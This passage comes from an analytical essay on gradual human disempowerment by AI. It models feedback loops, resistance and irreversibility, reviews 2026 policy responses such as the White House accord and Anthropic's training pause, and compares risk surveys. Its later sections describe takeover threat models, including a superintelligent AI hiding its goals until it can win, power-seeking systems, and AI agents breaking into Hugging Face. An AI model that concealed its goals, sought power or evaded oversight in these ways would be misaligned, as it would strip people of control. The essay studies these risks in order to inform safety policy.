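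1 + *km* + (*km*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *km*)

The total political loss is *k* times as large. The values below are invented, since nobody has measured *k* or *m*:

| *k* | *m* | Total economic loss | Total political loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Runs away | Runs away |

When *km* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left to lose or something changes *k* or *m*. The third row shows that one strong connection isn't enough to cause this if the connection back is weak.

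Adding culture as a third system makes a runaway loss easier. Suppose each point lost in the economy, the state or culture causes a loss of half a point in each of the other two. Every lost point then leads to one more in total, so the losses keep growing. With only the economy and the state, the same value of 0.5 added only a third to the economic loss.

The formula also applies to recovery. If *k* and *m* are both 0.9, people who win back one point of economic influence eventually regain 5.3 points. Strong connections therefore make both decline and recovery easier, as long as people can still start a recovery.

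The closest evidence about *k* comes from research on oil states, which is mixed. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic over time, which doesn't look like a runaway loss, but their rulers still needed soldiers and officials.

### Jedlička's critique

The formula leaves out resistance. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the main accounts of gradual disempowerment do too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both describe feedback that makes things worse but don't model feedback that would slow the process down. In his view, they also assume that technology largely determines what society does, and they treat people as onlookers.

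Jedlička expects organised opposition instead. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The people AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, among other issues, and won rules on its use. Society might divide into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it.

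People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Customers who think a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A forecast of disempowerment could have the opposite effect by prompting people to prevent it. Jedlička calls such a response a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect AI development. The name plays on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. A social singularity could happen first.

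Differences in institutions and in how people react to AI could also lead to several different futures. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social insurance than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly, so AI may spread differently from place to place. Early choices can also last a long time, much as a British law of 1846 settled the country's railway gauge. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel against it.

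Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments, while AI-run security forces could stop unrest early. But they say little about how opponents might organise and win. Jedlička is right that this is a gap, because the outcome depends on how strong resistance is compared with the pressures it faces.

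The formula can include this. If resistance wins back *r* points for each point lost, the total economic loss becomes

1 / (1 − *km* + *r*)

If *k* and *m* are both 0.9, an *r* of 0.3 reduces the total loss from 5.3 points to about 2. If *km* is 1.2, the loss grows without limit when there is no resistance, but an *r* of 0.5 keeps it to 3.3 points.

Jedlička's historical examples are weaker evidence that *r* will be large enough. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent troops against them, and the machines stayed. Industrial workers gained much more influence later, when factories needed them and they could strike. People whom AI had fully replaced would lack that advantage.

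He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He doesn't specify when each mechanism in his framework would be decisive. He accepts that past societies' success in escaping technological traps is partly survivorship bias, and that there is no guarantee it would be repeated. The critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that a loss of influence would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to think that people would win.

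### Who resisted in 2026

Forecasts have reached powerful people. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI systems gain control through good advice and a sham peace treaty. In July 2026, the nonprofit that produced it, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

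The US government's main response was voluntary. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

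In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

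The accord's auditors have no deadline. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, had already criticised a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which lets outside evaluators monitor its work. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank regulators are effective only because the government can punish banks that ignore them. Ignoring the accord's auditors carries no such penalty.

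The accord also mainly targets AI systems that misbehave, for example by breaking into other computers, so a perfectly obedient system could replace an entire ministry and still pass every audit.

Lawsuits have more force because courts can order companies to pay. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win, AI companies will have a reason to prevent some of the distorted beliefs that researchers found in conversations with Claude. But such cases rely on victims with identifiable injuries, and a citizen whose vote gradually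 matters less would have trouble showing a court what any one company had done to cause this.

### What the companies' slowdown achieves

Two leading companies have also proposed limits on themselves. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

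Anthropic's delay of one training run is evidence against the simplest version of the competitive argument, in which competition prevents any company from slowing down. But a delay can hurt the company and still give the world little extra time. The AI Futures Project estimates that this one postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic did not stop its other research.

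Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland's figures are for earlier milestones:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automatable (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
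|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later* | 3.5–5 months later* | 126 days later |

*Lifland's estimates are for a period of 60 to 90 days.

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. If the estimates are roughly right, even the longer wait would give lawmakers only a few extra months before AI could do most office work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the car needs to stop.

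*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposes legislation instead, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Lifland supports these measures and Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models. Such a law would have the penalties that the accord lacks.

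OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal on the same day, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objection is serious, because a company under pressure could improve its models in ways the measure doesn't capture.

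People responded quickly in 2026, as Jedlička would predict. Most of their measures were voluntary, temporary or only proposed, and nearly all concerned dangerous models and injured users. None would have stopped the insurers in the earlier example from dropping human review. Resistance to changes like that would have to come from unions, professional bodies, voters and courts, and it may not grow until many more people lose work or influence.

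### What would make the loss irreversible

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. People under a dictator may have very little say, but they can regain influence if the army changes sides or the dictator dies without a successor.

The loss could become permanent because resistance itself requires influence. Suppose *km* is 1.2, and resistance wins back 0.6 points for each point lost while people have all their present influence. If they have only half of it, resistance wins back half as much, and so on:

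| Influence remaining | *r* | Further loss caused by each lost point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 33% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 1.08 |

Above about a third, a small enough loss dies out. Below that, each loss leads to a larger one, and people can't recover by resisting as they did before. Nobody knows whether real societies have such a threshold or where it would be. But the example shows why resistance that works today may not work later, and why a protest movement that waits for unmistakable harm could be too late.

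Several changes could push people towards a threshold or remove ways back:

- People lose the skills and organisations they would need to run things themselves.
- Police and armies no longer contain enough people who could refuse an order.
- AI systems or their owners control the land, energy and factories that a recovery would need.
- People no longer remember or want the influence they have lost.

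The loss would be hardest to reverse from within if people no longer wanted to reverse it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* expresses doubt that an AI-free human culture will still exist for researchers to compare with or restore. Books and recordings from before AI would survive, but people would have to want to learn from them.

Differences between countries offer some protection. If one country kept human judges, officers and engineers, others could copy its methods and hire its experts. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind economically, so that the most powerful states would be those whose people had the least influence. They also regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. A stopgap can still be valuable if it keeps people above the threshold while they develop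 something better.

### Which measures could give warning

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might notice a gradual loss of control only after they have given up their authority. It suggests following measurements over time, as forecasters do, to detect the loss earlier. Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to measure, though each could mislead:

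| Measure | Possible warning sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | It rises quickly | Much output comes from people and AI together |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | People overturn fewer of them | The decisions may have improved |
| Spending by unsupervised AI systems | It grows faster than other spending | Companies may not report it |
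| Complexity of laws | Lawmakers can't understand them without AI | Laws were already complex before AI |
| AI's role in lobbying | Companies use it far more than citizens do | Its use may not change any votes |

A trend in any one measure of human influence would be weak evidence. If several measures worsened together, and changes in one regularly came before changes in another, that would suggest the losses were reinforcing each other. The most important evidence would be whether successive losses shrink or grow. Suppose a reliable index of human influence falls by 4 points one year, 3.2 the next and 2.6 the year after. Each fall is about 80% of the last, so if the pattern continues, the total loss will be about 20 points. Falls of 4, 4.4 and 4.8 points would instead suggest a runaway loss. The two series differ by only 1.2 points in the second year, so a rough index might not distinguish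 them in time.

Data on individuals could help too. Sharma and colleagues found that, in Claude conversations that users chose to rate, signs of users adopting distorted beliefs became markedly more common from June 2025. The share of interactions involving moderately vulnerable users also rose, reaching about 4% by November. But these figures don't measure the public's influence over governments and companies.

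*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a mathematical index for a person who takes advice from an AI system. The index compares what the person could have achieved without the adviser with what they actually achieve, judged by the goals they started with. It uses the original goals because an adviser could otherwise score well by persuading people to want whatever it gave them. The paper leaves such changes in people's goals to later work.

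Governments could test how well institutions manage without AI. A tax office might process one region's returns without it for a week each year and record the delays and errors. If the staff needed two days to catch up afterward in the first year and two months in the fifth, the office would be losing its ability to work without AI, even if its normal service had improved every year. Officials could then train more staff or have people keep doing some of the work while that was still fairly cheap.

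## How bad the outcome would be and how likely it is

People who could no longer run their tax offices and courts without AI might still live well. Researchers disagree about whether such dependence would be a disaster, and when they estimate how likely it is, they are often answering different questions.

### Three ways it could end

| End state | What people still have | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
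| Prosperous without influence | Income, health and personal freedom | AI systems or their owners run the world and keep providing for everyone |
| Poor or unfree | Their lives, but no secure food, housing or rights | Whoever is in control stops providing, or outbids people for what they need |
| Extinction | Nothing | AI activity takes or ruins something that every group of people needs |

The first state could turn into the second if a government or company cut off the payments that people lived on. That alone would not explain extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which analyses how AI could cause different catastrophes, points out that people live all over the world in different conditions, and some could adapt even if global institutions collapsed. Rising land prices, for example, might ruin tenants in cities but spare farmers who own their fields.

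Waste heat from machines could affect everyone, even if no machine wanted people dead. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines running on nuclear fusion doubled the world's energy use every five years, a growth rate made up for illustration, the waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight after about 46 years. That would be enough to warm the planet by at least 6°C.

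The growth of a machine economy could cause human extinction only if people couldn't stop it and whoever controlled the machines didn't care what happened to people. A very rich machine economy could move its factories into space or leave people a protected share of the Earth while giving up little of its wealth. Even slight concern for people might therefore prevent extinction, though it might not give them back any influence.

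### Is a comfortable life without influence a catastrophe?

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord count the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive. Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to permanent disempowerment. On this view, people who can't change course lose every better future they might have chosen. For example, if humanity had lost its influence in 1700, its new rulers might have kept slavery forever, because many societies accepted it at the time.

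People without influence also have no protection if conditions get worse. Suppose AI systems treat people well, but each year there is a 1% chance that this ends permanently. The chance that the good treatment lasts a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. People who still had influence could try to correct the problem when it appeared.

Others think life under benevolent AI custodians could be good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in an expertly managed society. The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined something similar in his Culture books, where people live long, free lives and AI "Minds" make most of the big decisions. Defenders of such a society can point out that human rule is dangerous too. If custodians had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, they would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, which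 might be better odds than people with nuclear weapons would have. Most individuals also have little influence over the world now.

A third view is that AI systems could be worthy successors. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines humanity's "mind children", and parents don't usually consider it a tragedy when their children become more capable than they are. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. People who hold this view care less about whether intelligent life stays human than about whether it continues and achieves more.

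The case for AI successors is much weaker if they aren't conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. 80,000 Hours worries that unconscious systems might gradually replace people, or that fierce competition between digital agents might leave little of value in the future.

The favourable views assume AI custodians that care about people, or AI successors whose lives are worth living. Competition between companies selects for systems that cut costs and win customers, which doesn't guarantee either. So even someone willing to hand over the future to the right AI systems has a reason to oppose losing it by accident.

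### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

A society can have little influence over its future and still have a good chance of regaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two quantities to express this. The first, *H*, is how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The second, *Q*, is the probability that they keep or regain meaningful influence, given some hazardous process such as widespread delegation to AI:

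Chance of permanent loss = 1 − *Q*

The following values are invented:

| Society | *H* | *Q* | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictatorship that still needs human soldiers and officials | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10% |
| A rich democracy that has handed its police and administration to AI | 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% |

People in the democracy have far more say today, but they are more likely to lose it permanently. A survey of how much influence citizens feel they have would not measure that risk. *Q* is also much harder to estimate than *H*, because people can fail to regain influence for 50 years and then succeed. Evidence that a loss is permanent has to show why no realistic way to regain influence remains.

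The analysis distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilisation beyond recovery, and disempowerment. Wealth alone doesn't show whether one of these has happened, because people can be rich but disempowered, or poor but able to rebuild. The outcomes can overlap, so their probabilities can't be added. For example, if the probability of extinction is 5% and the probability of disempowerment, including cases of extinction, is 20%, the probability of either is 20%, not 25%.

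A second formula separates outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

Total risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*꜀) + *s*

Here *p* is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, *Q*꜀ is the chance that no permanent outcome follows it, and *s* is the probability of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, including through a peaceful, gradual loss of influence. If *p* is 10%, *Q*꜀ is 80% and *s* is 6%, the total risk of a permanent outcome is 8%. Catastrophes contribute only 2 percentage points of that, so counting them alone would leave out three-quarters of the risk.

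The analysis doesn't estimate any of these numbers. It is mainly useful for checking what other people's estimates include.

### What the estimates cover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the most detailed estimates in 2021. Like Bales later, he divided the argument into premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
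| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid harmful power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
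| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result to 12%, and subtracting 10 lowers it to 2%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

As *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes, Carlsmith's figure covers only the period before 2070 and one type of scenario. It can include a slow takeover by AI systems that seek power, but not disempowerment through competition alone. In his last premise, he also treats such disempowerment as almost certain to be a catastrophe, which is disputed. Someone who put that chance at only 50% would get an overall estimate of 2.7%.

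Later surveys asked broader or different questions:

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Result | Does it cover gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Yes, if it is severe enough |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Yes, but combined with everything else |
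| AI experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | No |

The first row comes from Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 of whom answered this version of the question. The mean is over three times the median because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result doesn't show which outcome worries them.

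The second row comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which questioned 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. People who work on a risk usually already believe it is serious, and one commenter guessed that the invited group represented only about 30% of thinking in the field. Who answers can affect the results greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported a median answer of about 50% to a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event, before the event began.

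The leaders also disagreed about what they were estimating, so two people who expected the same future could give very different answers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it.

The expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey would count a world as free of catastrophe if everyone lived comfortably under AI control, or if the population shrank over centuries because people couldn't afford space for children. It also includes a question closer to political disempowerment. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become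 authoritarian by 2040. But this measures how much power rulers take from citizens, whether or not AI systems control anything.

Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people use different definitions and time periods. An estimate's wording can also change when others repeat it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the risk of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction, a much narrower claim.

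One exchange in the comments on the safety leaders' survey does distinguish losing control from extinction. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. Combining these guesses gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction and a 26% chance of one that leaves survivors.

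None of these estimates is specifically for a peaceful, gradual loss of influence. A low figure from a survey about mass deaths is therefore no evidence that gradual disempowerment is unlikely, and the safety leaders' high figure does little to show that it is likely. 80,000 Hours says only that the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain.

### Would a slow loss have time to happen?

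People can lose influence gradually only if nothing more sudden happens first. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. It used this term for the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

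Their main evidence is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. They calculate from it that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Simple extrapolations of recent trends now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

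The forecast deserves to be taken seriously, but much of it extends short trends at one company, and some of those trends are based on employees' own reports. A model whose earlier predictions were this far off may also be wrong about what happens next. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, other forecasters expected slower progress. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected this by 2028.

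If the AI Futures Project is right, much more capable systems may arrive before competition between companies can disempower people. In the earlier market example, companies that delegate decisions to AI start with 1% of the market. Even if they grow 50 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they have less than 5% after three years. To reach half the market by then, their sales relative to everyone else's would have to multiply by 4.6 every year.

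But existing institutions can hand decisions over to AI without being replaced by rivals. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If governments and other companies changed as quickly, much of the gradual scenario could happen in a few years. It would still happen in many small steps, but voters and courts would have far less time to respond to them.

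Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a more abrupt end. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't choose the goals their AI systems end up with after training. A superintelligent system would probably have goals that leave no place for people. It would hide these goals until it could win, and then use the Earth's resources to pursue them. Because the first failure would kill everyone, developers couldn't learn from it. On this view, a long period of comfortable disempowerment is unlikely, since very few goals are best served by keeping people comfortable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom above 95%.

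The argument depends on one AI system, or several cooperating ones, gaining a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. It is weaker if progress is uneven, or if several AI systems of similar ability, some of them loyal to people, watch one another. But it doesn't depend on the slow changes in wages and institutions that the competitive version requires.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) thinks today's AI agents are too unreliable for a sudden takeover. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would complete a 20-step plan only about 36% of the time, and a failed attempt may alert people. Skorburg expects companies to make up for this unreliability mostly by reorganising human work around AI, and worries more about that than about a rebellion. Waymo took a similar approach with self-driving taxis, first running them in Phoenix suburbs with predictable roads and weather,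 and using the data from those trips to improve the cars. Reorganising offices to suit AI could make it more useful but leave people less able to do without it.

AI agents' unreliability offers less protection when they can try repeatedly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made many mistakes but still got in. If reorganising work makes AI more reliable, it also increases people's dependence on AI and removes the protection that unreliability gives against a sudden takeover.

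Some people who took the slow route seriously now worry about the near future. Paul Christiano, who described a gradual failure in 2019 and now works at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Among the safety leaders, those who expected advanced AI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was weak and explained only about 6% of the variation in their answers.

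An abrupt takeover can make gradual disempowerment less likely simply by happening first:

Chance of a gradual loss = (1 − *a*) × *g*

Here *a* is the chance that an abrupt takeover comes first, and *g* is the chance of a gradual loss if it doesn't. If *a* is 30% and *g* is 20%, the chance of a gradual loss is 14%, and the chance of losing control either way is 44%. Suppose better alignment cuts *a* to 5% but leaves competition unchanged, so *g* stays at 20%. The total falls to 24%, but the chance of a gradual loss rises to 19% because an abrupt takeover is less likely to happen first.
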